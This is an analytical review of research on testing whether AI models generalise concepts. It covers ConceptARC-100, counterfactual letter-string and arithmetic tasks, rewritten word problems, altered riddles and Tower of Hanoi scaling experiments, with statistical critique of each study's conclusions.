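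Automatic generation can easily produce nonsensical tasks, so the researchers reviewed every one. An assistant found that 6.2% applied their rule inconsistently or had examples that fitted more than one rule, and the team corrected these. A second reviewer then found only four faulty tasks among the 1,600. An annotator who didn't know the intended concepts identified them correctly for 96.75% of the tasks.

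These checks are thorough, but they don't provide a human baseline. Reviewers saw whole tasks, with the test examples beside the original three. Confirming that a rule is clear under those conditions is easier than discovering it from three examples and drawing the answer without a mistake.

### One rule, ten inputs

Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, did best of the eight reasoning models in the study, solving 63.5% of the individual test inputs. Gemma-4-31B solved 58.0% and GPT-OSS-120B 45.4%, while the older Qwen3-32B solved only 10.5%.

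Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one input in 93.2% of the tasks, but all ten in only 23.2%. Mondorf and colleagues conclude that models struggle to apply a rule consistently. That is true, but the second figure needs comparing with the independence baseline. If the model had an independent 63.5% chance on every input, it would solve all ten with probability

$$0.635^{10} \approx 0.011.$$

That is about 17 tasks out of 1,600, but the model completed about 370. It also failed all ten inputs on about 109 tasks, which under the same assumption would probably not happen even once. Its successes and failures therefore cluster strongly by task.

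Some of the clustering arises because some concepts are easier than others. Calculating the baseline separately for each concept and averaging the results raises it from 1.1% to 3.6%, so most of the clustering must come from differences between tasks on the same concept. We would expect this if the model can reliably work out some rules and not others. The ten inputs share one rule and the same three examples, so a model that can easily spot the rule will probably do well on all of them.

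That leaves the 70% of tasks on which Qwen3.5-27B solved some inputs and failed others. There are several ways this could happen:

- **It finds the rule only some of the time.** The researchers ran every test input separately, so the model had to work out the rule afresh each time. When Beger and colleagues ran three other models repeatedly on the same inputs, the stated rules fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases.
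- **It has the rule but makes slips.** A solver that knew the rule and made a mistake on 5% of grids would complete only 60% of the tasks.
- **It has a rule that works only on some inputs.** In one task, the solver has to turn a line green if another object encloses it. A model that turned every line green would be right whenever the input had no lines outside an enclosure.

Only the last of these is a shortcut. Running each input many times would help to identify it, since slips should affect different inputs from run to run, whereas a partial rule should keep failing on the same ones. *PotARCin* (2026), another set of ARC-style tests, includes a check designed to separate true inconsistency from the drop in score that automatically follows from requiring several successes at once.

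Faulty tasks could also lower the figure. In 68.9% of the tasks, every one of the ten inputs was solved by at least one model, so impossible inputs can't explain most of the 77% of tasks that Qwen3.5-27B didn't complete. Any remaining faults are more likely to be in the other 31% of tasks, which each contain at least one input that no model solved.

A model that solves all ten inputs can reliably apply one rule, but this doesn't show that it has the concept. Ten grids that all require turning enclosed lines green contain different scenes but share the same rule. The evidence on concept variation comes from a model's accuracy across the 100 tasks for a concept, each with a different rule.

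### Why scores fell on the new tasks

The table compares Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on the original ConceptARC and on ConceptARC-100 for six of the concepts. The scores for people come from the 2023 study, which allowed three guesses, while the model had one.

| Concept | People, original set | Qwen3.5-27B, original set | Qwen3.5-27B, new set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center | 94% | 97.8% | 83.3% |
| Above and Below | 90% | 93.3% | 73.4% |
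| Complete Shape | 85% | 78.9% | 77.0% |
| Order | 83% | 73.3% | 40.3% |
| Same and Different | 88% | 95.6% | 36.3% |
| Count | 88% | 91.1% | 33.3% |
| All 16 concepts | 91% | 86.7% | 63.5% |

All eight models did worse on the new set, and their average fell from 54% to 31%. The original tasks have been public since 2023, so an obvious possible explanation is that the models saw them in training. Mondorf and colleagues judged the new tasks to be no harder than the old ones and think the drop may support this explanation.

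The drop is very uneven, though. Qwen3.5-27B lost less than two points on "Complete Shape" but nearly 60 each on "Count" and "Same and Different", which together account for almost a third of its total loss. If a model had memorised the original set, its old scores should be inflated for most concepts.

A simpler explanation for the low score on "Count" is the change in output format. The original tasks usually require the answer as a separate bar, while the new ones require coloured bars or stripes drawn over the input grid. A model could count correctly and still draw the stripe wrong, so the low score is weak evidence that models can't count. Using separate bars in the new tasks would make the test fairer.

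Without those two concepts, the average loss is still 18 points, which could be due to either contamination or harder tasks. Mondorf and colleagues have already rewritten all the original ConceptARC tasks as programs, so they could use the generator to produce fresh inputs for the old rules. If scores fell on those inputs, memorised answers would be the likely reason for the loss. If scores held up, the new tasks are probably harder, or the models have memorised the rules as well as the answers.

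The prompt, which told models to give only the answer, may also have lowered scores on both sets. The same minimal prompt had lowered GPT-4's scores in 2023. Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, so they may need less guidance than GPT-4 did, but nobody has checked this on the new tasks.

Mondorf and colleagues tested only open models, so that others could reproduce the results. Their best model, Qwen3.5-27B, was fairly strong by recent standards. It scored almost ten points higher on the original set than o3 had, although the prompts differed and contamination may have helped it. The leading closed models of late 2026 may do much better than 23.2%, so that figure is not an estimate of their performance.

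### A small network with more examples

Another result makes a high score on all ten inputs harder to interpret. Besides the reasoning models, Mondorf and colleagues tested VARC, a network with only 18 million parameters that treats each puzzle as an image. It learned from scratch, using the ConceptARC-100 tasks themselves. For each task, it also learned an embedding, a list of 512 numbers meant to encode the rule.

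With three examples per task, VARC solved 17.6% of the test inputs and completed 2% of the tasks. The researchers then used the generator to give it 24 examples per task and retrained it. It solved 77.4% of the same inputs and completed 58.3% of the tasks, far more than Qwen3.5-27B.

The comparison was uneven because VARC trained on examples of every rule in the test, while the reasoning models had three examples in a prompt and no training on the set. Mondorf and colleagues didn't report how Qwen3.5-27B performs with 24 examples. The result suggests that three examples often don't give VARC enough information to rule out partial rules and shortcuts. People may need fewer examples because they have expectations about objects and space that VARC lacks.

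A system can be consistent within each task but have little ability to infer new rules. Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks*, studied VARC on simple rules such as moving an object a certain number of cells. It could handle new rules that lay between the ones it had trained on, but not rules outside that range, whereas someone who understands "move left" as a concept can move an object six cells as easily as five.

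### How the models represent the tasks

A model's internal state might reveal whether it treats two tasks on the same concept as alike. Mondorf and colleagues recorded this state at each layer of Qwen3.5-27B, just after the model read the third example of a task. They repeated this with eight different sets of examples and averaged the results to get one representation per task.

They then chose a reference task, a second task that shared a label with it, and a third that didn't. The label could be the concept, layout, selector or action. They measured how often the second task was closer to the reference task than the third was. If the model's representations were unrelated to the label, this would happen 50% of the time.

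In the early layers, tasks with similar layouts were closest together. In deeper layers, the action mattered most. At the layer where this effect peaked, the figures were 73.4% for action, 64.5% for concept, 62.5% for layout and 57.7% for selector. The other models tested followed a similar pattern.

Tasks with the same action might simply look alike, since recolouring an object changes a grid differently from moving it. The researchers therefore limited the comparison to tasks with the same type of layout and similar grid sizes, colours and numbers of changed cells. The figure for action fell only to 71.6%. It was 60.0% when they measured closeness using visual features of the grids instead of the model's internal state. The model's grouping by action evidently reflects more than appearance, at least for the features they measured.

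This is good evidence that the model represents recolouring, for example, in a similar way across very different puzzles. The evidence is much weaker for "Inside and Outside", which depends mainly on the selector, and the selector had the weakest effect of the four. Even the 64.5% for concept is partly due to concepts like "Copy", for which the concept and the action are nearly the same.

A model might still encode a concept without placing all the tasks that use it close together. Deliège and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify a ConceptARC task's concept from VARC's embedding alone. When they learned the embedding while keeping the rest of the network fixed, the classifier was right 60.6% of the time, compared with 6.2% for guessing. With the usual procedure, which adjusts everything at once, the classifier was right only 21.3% of the time.

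None of these measurements shows that a model uses the information when it solves a puzzle. Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the link between representation and behaviour as correlational. In a clear example of the problem, Deliège and colleagues set VARC's task embedding to zeros or random numbers and let the rest of the network adapt to each new puzzle. Accuracy hardly dropped, so the network evidently didn't need the embedding.

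In the ConceptARC-100 experiments, VARC did not adapt in this way, so it probably depended more on its embeddings to determine which rule to apply. Qwen3.5-27B can refer back to the examples while it works, and may never use the grouping by action. Qu and Gomes addressed the same uncertainty in word problems by altering a model's internal state and watching its answers change. Mondorf and colleagues suggest similarly pushing the representation of one task towards a cluster of others. If this made a model move an object it would otherwise have recoloured, that would show that the representation helps to determine the answer.

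## Experiments that change the wording, symbols or rules of a problem

Researchers also vary a problem by changing a convention it relies on, such as the order of the alphabet, while keeping the reasoning it needs the same. They call the result a counterfactual task. A solver that has learned the concept should be able to apply it under the new convention, but one that has mostly memorised results under the usual convention will struggle.

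*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) presents a set of these tasks, including arithmetic in base nine. In ordinary arithmetic, 35 + 26 is 61. In base nine, each column carries at nine instead of ten, so 5 + 6 leaves 2 and carries 1, and the answer is 62. The procedure for adding is the same, but most sums memorised in base ten are wrong.

*A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) describes an experiment that tested models including GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 on 11 tasks under familiar and unfamiliar conventions. The models did substantially worse under the unfamiliar conventions, whether or not the prompt asked them to reason step by step, though they usually beat chance. The researchers also asked simple questions to check that the models understood each new convention. GPT-4 usually passed, so misunderstood instructions don't explain most of its drop in performance.

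All these models are now several generations old. Most people would also make more mistakes in base nine, so such a gap means little without human scores. Experiments on letter strings include human scores.

### One analogy in three alphabets

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed letter-string analogies as a miniature world for studying how people draw analogies, and Mitchell worked with him on computer models that solved them. The solver sees one string change into another and has to change a new string in the same way. Here is the same analogy in three alphabets:

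| Alphabet | Example | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | a b c d → a b c e | q r s t → ? | q r s u |
| Ordinary, with b and u swapped | a u c d → a u c e | q r s t → ? | q r s b |
| Symbols: ★ ■ ● ▲ ♦ ○ □ △ ♣ ♥ | ★ ■ ● ▲ → ★ ■ ● ♦ | ○ □ △ ♣ → ? | ○ □ △ ♥ |

The rule is always to replace the last item with its successor, the next item in the alphabet. In the second row, a solver that reverts to the ordinary alphabet will answer q r s u. In the third row, it has no familiar order to revert to and must use the one printed in the question.

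These problems don't have a single correct answer. Someone who answers q r s e in the first row has followed the rule "replace the last letter with e", which also fits the example. In the studies below, the researchers judged for themselves which answer showed abstract reasoning and counted only that one as correct. On a simple problem like this, most people give the same answer.

### GPT-3 against students

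In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) tested GPT-3 and students at the University of California, Los Angeles, on letter strings and three other kinds of analogy. On letter strings, GPT-3's odds of a right answer were 1.76 times the students'. If students got 50% right, for example, GPT-3 would get about 64% right.

GPT-3 also beat the average student on digit matrices, a text version of Raven's puzzles that the researchers invented for the study. In a simple one, the rows are 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 blank, and the answer is 6. When solvers had to produce the answer, GPT-3's odds of getting it right were 1.88 times the students' odds, though the best student got every problem right.

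GPT-3 and the students also tended to make more errors on the same types of problem, and the digit matrices were new, so they could not have been in GPT-3's training data. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy without training on these tasks.

### People and GPT models on the altered problems

Lewis and Mitchell (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated three of the four tests using altered problems. They compared people recruited online with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models had to answer without writing out their working.

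The letter-string problems used alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters shuffled, or with symbols in place of letters. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% accuracy across all the alphabets, compared with 49% for GPT-3, 45% for GPT-4 and 35% for GPT-3.5. People's accuracy stayed about the same across alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell, most of all with symbols.

People also outscored every model in the ordinary alphabet, although GPT-3 had earlier beaten the students there. The new participants did better on the simplest problems than the students had, while the models' scores had not dropped much. The participants may have done better because they were a different group or received different instructions. A claim that a model has reached human level evidently depends a good deal on which people it is compared with.

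People also did badly on harder problems, in which the new string differs from the example in some additional way, such as running backwards or having every letter doubled. With one such difference, people averaged 36% and GPT-4 averaged 27%. With three, people averaged 26% and GPT-4 averaged 20%. These problems are a weak test of robustness because accuracy is already too low to fall much further.

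Some wrong answers followed a valid rule that the testers hadn't intended. Lewis and Mitchell judged this to be true of 39% of the human errors and 22% of the GPT-4 errors they sampled. If those rates held for all errors on the simplest problems, counting such answers as correct would raise people's accuracy to about 85% and GPT-4's to about 57%, narrowing the gap only slightly.

For the digit matrices, they either moved the blank from the bottom-right corner to a random cell or replaced the digits with symbols.

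| | Original | Blank moved | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Moving the blank lowered both models' accuracy by 33 points but did not affect people's. This may be because a language model works by continuing a text. When the blank comes last, the answer is what comes next, but a blank in the middle also requires using what comes after it. GPT-4 correctly identified the blank's position in all nine cases, so it had at least understood the layout. Its 81% accuracy on the original problems, which was better than the human average, therefore depended partly on the blank coming last.

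The symbols did almost no harm in the matrices, although they had done the most harm in letter strings, probably because these matrices didn't depend on order. The symbols have no order, so the researchers left out the matrices in which digits rise or fall. A solver only had to track which symbols were the same, whereas in letter strings it had to look up an unfamiliar sequence. Unfamiliar symbols therefore don't seem to be a problem in themselves.

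### Answer order and paraphrase in stories

The third test used 18 sets of short stories. In one set, a mule finds some pears he suspects are rotten and is disappointed that he can't reach them to check. The solver has to choose the better analogy from two other stories, both about a girl who can't afford some records. In the better analogy, which has the same chain of causes, she suspects the records are bad and wants to buy them to find out. In the other story, she wants the records and decides they are probably boring only after learning that she can't afford them.

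GPT-4 chose correctly for all 18 stories when the right answer came first, but for only 13 when it came second. People scored 78% in both orders. If order made no difference to GPT-4, its five errors would all occur with the same order about one time in 16, so this experiment alone is weak evidence. Webb and colleagues' data showed the same pattern, with 16 correct when the right answer came first and 11 when it came second, but they used the same 18 stories, so their result is not fully independent evidence.

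Lewis and Mitchell also noticed that the correct story often matched the original sentence by sentence, so a solver could succeed by comparing surface wording. When they paraphrased the correct stories to remove the match, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72% and people's fell from 78% to 70%. Both had apparently used the surface match, but there were too few stories to establish that GPT-4 relied on it more.

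### The counting objection

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell and a similar critique by Damian Hodel and Jevin West. Neither critique included the altered matrices, so the reply is about letter strings.

Webb and colleagues' main argument is that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. In an alphabet from Hodel and West, one stretch runs b f z t n and a later one runs p d i c s. The solver is told that b f z t becomes b f z n and must work out what p d i c becomes. Webb and colleagues hold that this requires converting the letters to their positions in the alphabet. Since b is the sixth letter, the first string is 6 7 8 9 and becomes 6 7 8 10. The letters p d i c are 21 22 23 24, so they become 21 22 23 25, which is p d i s. Language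 models of the time were notoriously bad at counting items in a list. A model might understand the analogy but fail because it miscounted, so counting is a task demand of the kind Hu and Frank described.

To test this, the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code, without telling it to use code or mentioning positions. GPT-4 usually wrote a short program to look up each letter's position, then worked out the rule and explained it accurately. Its overall accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from people's on the same kinds of problem, while GPT-4 without code did much worse.

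Hodel and West's problems were online before GPT-4's training data ended, so they could have been in that data. To check for this contamination, the researchers repeated the test with a newly shuffled alphabet and got nearly identical results.

The reply lists GPT-4's errors by type of rule, and the model's scores can be calculated from that list. Half of the problems used neighbouring letters, and half used letters two places apart.

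| Rule | Right answers out of 20 | Wrong answers that fit another valid rule |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the last letter with its successor | 19 | 0 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 18 | 1 |
| Replace the first letter with its predecessor | 16 | 0 |
| Extend the sequence | 11 | 0 |
| Sort the letters | 6 | 6 |
| Repair a letter that is out of sequence | 0 | 16 |

The extension problems support the counting explanation well. GPT-4 solved all ten problems with steps of 1 but only one of the ten with steps of 2. Of those ten, it used code to measure the step only in the one it solved. In the other nine, it assumed the step was 1.

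Trouble with counting can't explain the last two rows, where GPT-4 failed to sort or repair a string, because it is easy to see that a string is out of order once the letters are converted to numbers. Many of GPT-4's answers followed more literal rules, such as "swap the second and fourth letters". Webb and colleagues point out that people make errors of this kind at a similar rate, but noticing the more abstract rule is much of what letter-string problems are meant to test.

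Besides access to code, the experiment changed whether GPT-4 could write out its reasoning. With code, it could and usually did. Without code, it was told to give only the answer. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the written reasoning. Testing GPT-4 with written reasoning but no code would have separated the two effects.

### How much the exchange settles

Lewis and Mitchell answered that solving the problem only requires seeing which letter comes next in the printed alphabet, not knowing that p is the 21st letter. When asked directly, GPT-4 identified the next letter in a shuffled or symbolic alphabet every time and the previous letter at least 97% of the time.

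This weakens the counting objection but doesn't rule it out. Naming one letter's successor is easier than recognising that b f z t is an unbroken run, finding what changed and applying the change elsewhere, all without writing anything down. If each step were still 97% reliable, four in a row would succeed 89% of the time, far more often than GPT-4 did. But a model may be less reliable at each step when it has to do them all at once.

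Both sides' results show that GPT-4's score in the ordinary alphabet overstated how well it could apply the same rules elsewhere when it had to answer immediately. They also show that it was not just reciting the alphabet, since with code it solved 19 of 20 successor problems in an order that no training text would have taught it. The remaining dispute is whether looking up an unfamiliar order is part of the concept of succession or a separate obstacle to applying it. More letter-string problems can't settle this, and *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey that reviews the exchange, similarly concludes that counterfactual examples cannot definitively explain such behaviour.

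The moved blank is better evidence against robust reasoning in these models, because it involves no counting and no new symbols.

Later results for letter strings are patchy. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) still relies on the GPT-3 to GPT-4 results. On a related task, *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) reports that Claude 3 matched people while GPT-4 did not. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested two small open models in the ordinary alphabet. With two worked examples, both largely solved successor problems but did worse on predecessor problems. One, a Gemma model, always copied the unchanged last letter correctly but got the changed first letter right only 23.6% of the time. It may have missed the rule, or found it but not known which letter comes before which.

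The closest test of a leading 2026 model is one of the 13 changes that Golikov and colleagues made to competition problems. It replaces words with their opposites and tells the model, for instance, that "most" now means "least". At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 lost little accuracy across the 13 changes overall. This suggests that a strong model with time to reason can follow an arbitrary convention, at least when the prompt states it.

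### Changes that keep the method and changes that break it

Shuffling the alphabet doesn't change the method of solving a problem. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) compares changes of that kind with changes that do affect the method, using two versions of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. According to *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025), the simple version makes a minor change that doesn't affect the method, while the hard version changes the problem so fundamentally that the original method no longer works.

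In an invented example, the original asks for the sum of the solutions of

$$x^2 - 7x + 10 = 0.$$

The solutions are 2 and 5, so the sum is 7. A well-known trick gives this immediately, because the sum is always the middle coefficient with its sign reversed. A simple change replaces the equation with $x^2 - 9x + 14 = 0$, and the trick still works. A hard change replaces $x$ in the middle term with its absolute value:

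$$x^2 - 7|x| + 10 = 0.$$

The solutions are now 2, −2, 5 and −5, which add up to 0. The equation looks almost the same, but anyone who applies the trick will answer 7.

Changing the numbers in a problem detects a solver that has memorised the answer. A hard change can also detect one that has memorised which method to use for each kind of problem. GSM-Symbolic's new names and numbers can't detect this second kind of memorisation.

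However, hard versions also tend to need more skill, so a fall in accuracy alone doesn't show that a model misapplied the old method. Looking at the wrong answers helps identify the cause. If a model answers 7 to the last equation, it probably used the trick, whereas 14 suggests some other mistake.

### The same sum in a new story

The program in *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to change what school word problems are about while keeping the numbers, calculation and answer the same. For example, a spreading plague becomes a spreading rumour. Two reviewers checked every rewritten problem and found that fewer than 3% fell below the standard for good quality.

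This makes it easy to generate new versions because nobody has to work out new answers, but a model that recognised the numbers could still recall the original answer. The researchers therefore applied the same rewriting to GSM-Symbolic, whose numbers had already changed. The table shows how many percentage points some of the models lost compared with the original GSM8K problems. "Minimal" and "medium" are settings for how much a model reasons before it answers.

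| Model | Paraphrase | New story | New names and numbers | New numbers and new story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium) | 0.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 1.2 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.1 (minimal) | 2.0 | 4.7 | 2.2 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8 | 3.5 | 0.9 | 6.7 |
| o3 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.1 | 6.8 | 3.4 | 9.7 |

Plain rewording now has almost no effect on scores. GPT-5 at its medium setting scored a tenth of a point lower when problems were paraphrased, and its loss was only slightly larger when names and numbers were changed. More reasoning made GPT-5 slightly more robust on every measure.

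The losses from new stories look more serious, but the way the researchers selected problems inflates them. They gave each rewritten problem to three reference models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B). If all three solved it, the researchers kept it only if its similarity in wording to the original fell within a certain range. This removed some problems that models found easy, while the original set kept its easy problems.

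An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose new stories make no difference, every model gets 99% of the easy problems and 60% of the hard ones right, and one problem in ten is hard. Overall accuracy is then 95.1%. If the filter discards half of the problems that all three reference models solve, accuracy on the rest is 92.7%. This loss of 2.4 points is close to GPT-5's 2.6, even though the new stories have no effect in the example. If the filter discards all of the problems that the three models solve, accuracy falls to about 70%, a relative drop of 26%. Singh and colleagues report an average relative drop of about 28% under their strictest filter.

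The real filter differs in its details from the one in this example, so the example doesn't prove that the losses are an artefact. All 14 model settings did worse on the new stories, and every loss was statistically significant. But a filter that favours hard problems would also produce losses in every model. A fair comparison would apply the same filter to both the original and rewritten problems, or to neither.

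### Riddles without the trick

Removing the trick from a riddle makes the usual method of solving it fail without making the problem harder. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. One riddle asks how a cowboy can arrive in town on Friday, spend three days there and leave on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and the answer is that Monday is three days after Friday.

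They tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with extended reasoning off. They also tested 100 people, mostly excluding answers to riddles that participants already knew.

| | Real riddles | Trick removed | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | 65.8% |

All nine models did worse on problems altered to remove the trick, and 90.8% of their errors on those problems came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. The altered problems need only a literal reading, so difficulty can't explain the drop.

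Memorisation can probably explain the gap between the original and altered riddles. To measure it, the researchers showed each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. We would expect this pattern if a model recognises a riddle and recalls its trick. It's hard to think of another difference between famous and obscure riddles that would help a model with the original but hurt it with a near-copy.

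People and models were about equally accurate over both sets together, but they had opposite biases. Someone who took every question literally would do very well with the trick removed and badly on real riddles, and people's results tend toward that pattern. The human scores are therefore not evidence that people choose their strategy more flexibly than models do.

Gemini 3.1 Pro largely avoided the bias. It got 91% over both sets, so even if it solved every real riddle, it must have solved at least about 82% of the altered ones. People did no better on the altered riddles and far worse on the real ones. The other leading models still scored lower on the altered riddles than on the real ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the two largest drops.

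People can also make mistakes when a single word changes. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that small changes to everyday problems about cause and effect led people and language models into similar errors. For 15 of 22 combinations of problem type and format, one model's answers matched individual people's answers as closely as people's answers matched one another. A model that misses a one-word change may therefore be making the same kind of mistake as a hurried person.

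With extended reasoning, a model might notice that the cowboy leaves on a Monday before it settles on the horse as the answer. Running the same 30 pairs with reasoning turned on would show whether the bias persists in the mode people now use for difficult questions.

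## Experiments that make the problem larger

Someone who has learned long multiplication on three-digit numbers can also multiply ten-digit numbers, given time and paper. Enlarging a problem tests whether an AI system has likewise learned a procedure it can apply to longer inputs, or has only memorised short cases, in which case it should fail. GSM-Symbolic included a small test of this kind, adding clauses that each required another step, and accuracy fell as clauses were added.

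But slips also become more likely as a problem grows, so a tester has to know how far to expect accuracy to fall from slips alone.

### How small errors add up

Much of this research uses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks in order of size. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move $n$ disks, you move the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, move the largest to the target peg, and then move the $n-1$ disks onto it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes $2^n-1$ moves.

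Suppose a solver gets each move right with probability $p$, its errors are independent and it never corrects them. It then completes the puzzle with probability

$$p^{\,2^n-1}.$$

| Disks | Moves | $p$ = 99% | $p$ = 99.9% | $p$ = 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% | 66% |

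Each extra disk roughly squares the success rate. A solver that gets 99.9% of moves right completes the whole puzzle 88% of the time with seven disks, but only 2% of the time with twelve. On a chart of success rate against the number of disks, this looks like a sudden collapse, although the solver hasn't changed.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to ask how long a task can be before the success rate drops to $s$. The answer is

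$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For a success rate of 50%, this gives 69 steps at 99% reliability per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. An improvement of 0.9 percentage points per step therefore allows tasks about ten times as long.

The shape of a decline with size is therefore more informative than the decline itself, which does not prove that a concept is missing. A solver that had memorised the solutions for up to seven disks would score 100% at seven and zero at eight. A tester can distinguish memorisation from accumulated errors by estimating $p$ from small puzzles, using it to predict the scores on larger ones and comparing the predictions with the results.

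### Multiplication

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) applies a version of this argument to multiplication. It splits the product of an $m$-digit and an $n$-digit number into $n$ simpler products, one for each digit of the second number, followed by an addition. Suppose a model gets each simpler product wrong with a fixed probability and always adds correctly. Wrong products rarely cancel out, so the chance of a wrong answer approaches 100% as $n$ grows. With a 2% error rate, all the simpler products would be right 67% of the time when the second number has 20 digits, and 13% of the time when it has 100.

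The proof shows that long products will go wrong. It doesn't show why, because it applies equally to a clerk who understands multiplication perfectly but makes occasional slips.

The same study's experiments led to the stronger suggestion that language models lack the expressive power to compute functions built from simpler ones. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, dispute this for current models, because writing out intermediate steps increases what a model can compute. They had models multiply 7,869 by longer and longer numbers. They then told Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite each number as a polynomial, so that 7,869 becomes $7x^3+8x^2+6x+9$, and to multiply the polynomials. With this prompt, Flash did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary one.

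The polynomial labels every digit with its place. The improvement suggests that many of Flash's errors came from losing track of digits' places, although the prompt also specified a method, which may have helped by itself.

### *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known experiments on problem size are in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), by a team at Apple that included Iman Mirzadeh, who had led the work on GSM-Symbolic. The team was dissatisfied with mathematics benchmarks, partly because of contamination. Models had done worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although people had done better. The researchers therefore chose four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules.

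In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a line must swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over a checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Blocks World requires rearranging stacks of blocks into a given order.

| Puzzle | What grows | Shortest solution | Roughly where accuracy collapsed |
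|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | $n$ disks | $2^n-1$ moves | 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | $n$ checkers of each colour | $(n+1)^2-1$ moves | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | $n$ pairs | grows roughly in line with $n$ | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | $n$ blocks | grows roughly in line with $n$ | 30 blocks |

The experiments mainly compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. Each model had about 25 attempts at each size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move and failed any attempt that included an illegal one, but it accepted detours made of legal moves.

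On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored close to zero on large ones. As the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve such problems.

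The researchers then put an algorithm in the prompt for two of the puzzles. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They found this surprising, because following a procedure should take much less work than discovering one.

The Tower of Hanoi result is informative because the prompt contained the standard recursive procedure, so the models' difficulty must have been mostly in carrying it out. The models may well have been able to produce this procedure without the prompt. The Checker Jumping result is less informative because the algorithm in that prompt is a backtracking search, which tries possible moves and retreats from dead ends. A model that followed it would still have had to find the solution.

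### Output limits, impossible crossings and programs

*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, took the results as further evidence that language models can't reason reliably beyond their training distribution. Others thought the experiments were at fault. The Alignment Forum post *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* warned against favouring the more interesting hypothesis over mundane explanations.

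*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Lawsen says Claude Opus mostly wrote, proposed several such explanations. One was the length of the output. In someone else's replication, a model stopped partway through its list of moves, writing "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". A marking program counts that as a failure even if the model could have continued.

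The token limit can't explain the collapse. By Lawsen's estimate, each move takes about ten tokens, so the eight-disk solution needs about 2,550 of the 64,000 available. An earlier version of his reply assumed that models write out the whole list again at every step, which would have used up the limit at about seven disks, but he withdrew that assumption. He now argues that models deliberately stop before the limit forces them to. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the first mistake usually comes early, around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for eight disks. Deliberate stopping probably accounts for some failures, but finding out how many would require reading the failed answers.

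In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models fail at the Tower of Hanoi because the required output is too long. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at around eight disks, so output length was not the whole problem. The researchers attribute the rest to limits of cognition. However, splitting the solution into short requests doesn't reduce the number of moves that have to be right, so an occasional mistake would still ruin longer solutions.

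Lawsen objected that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot all cross in a boat that holds three, yet the original experiments counted these instances as failures. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed them, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. They point out that most models had already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

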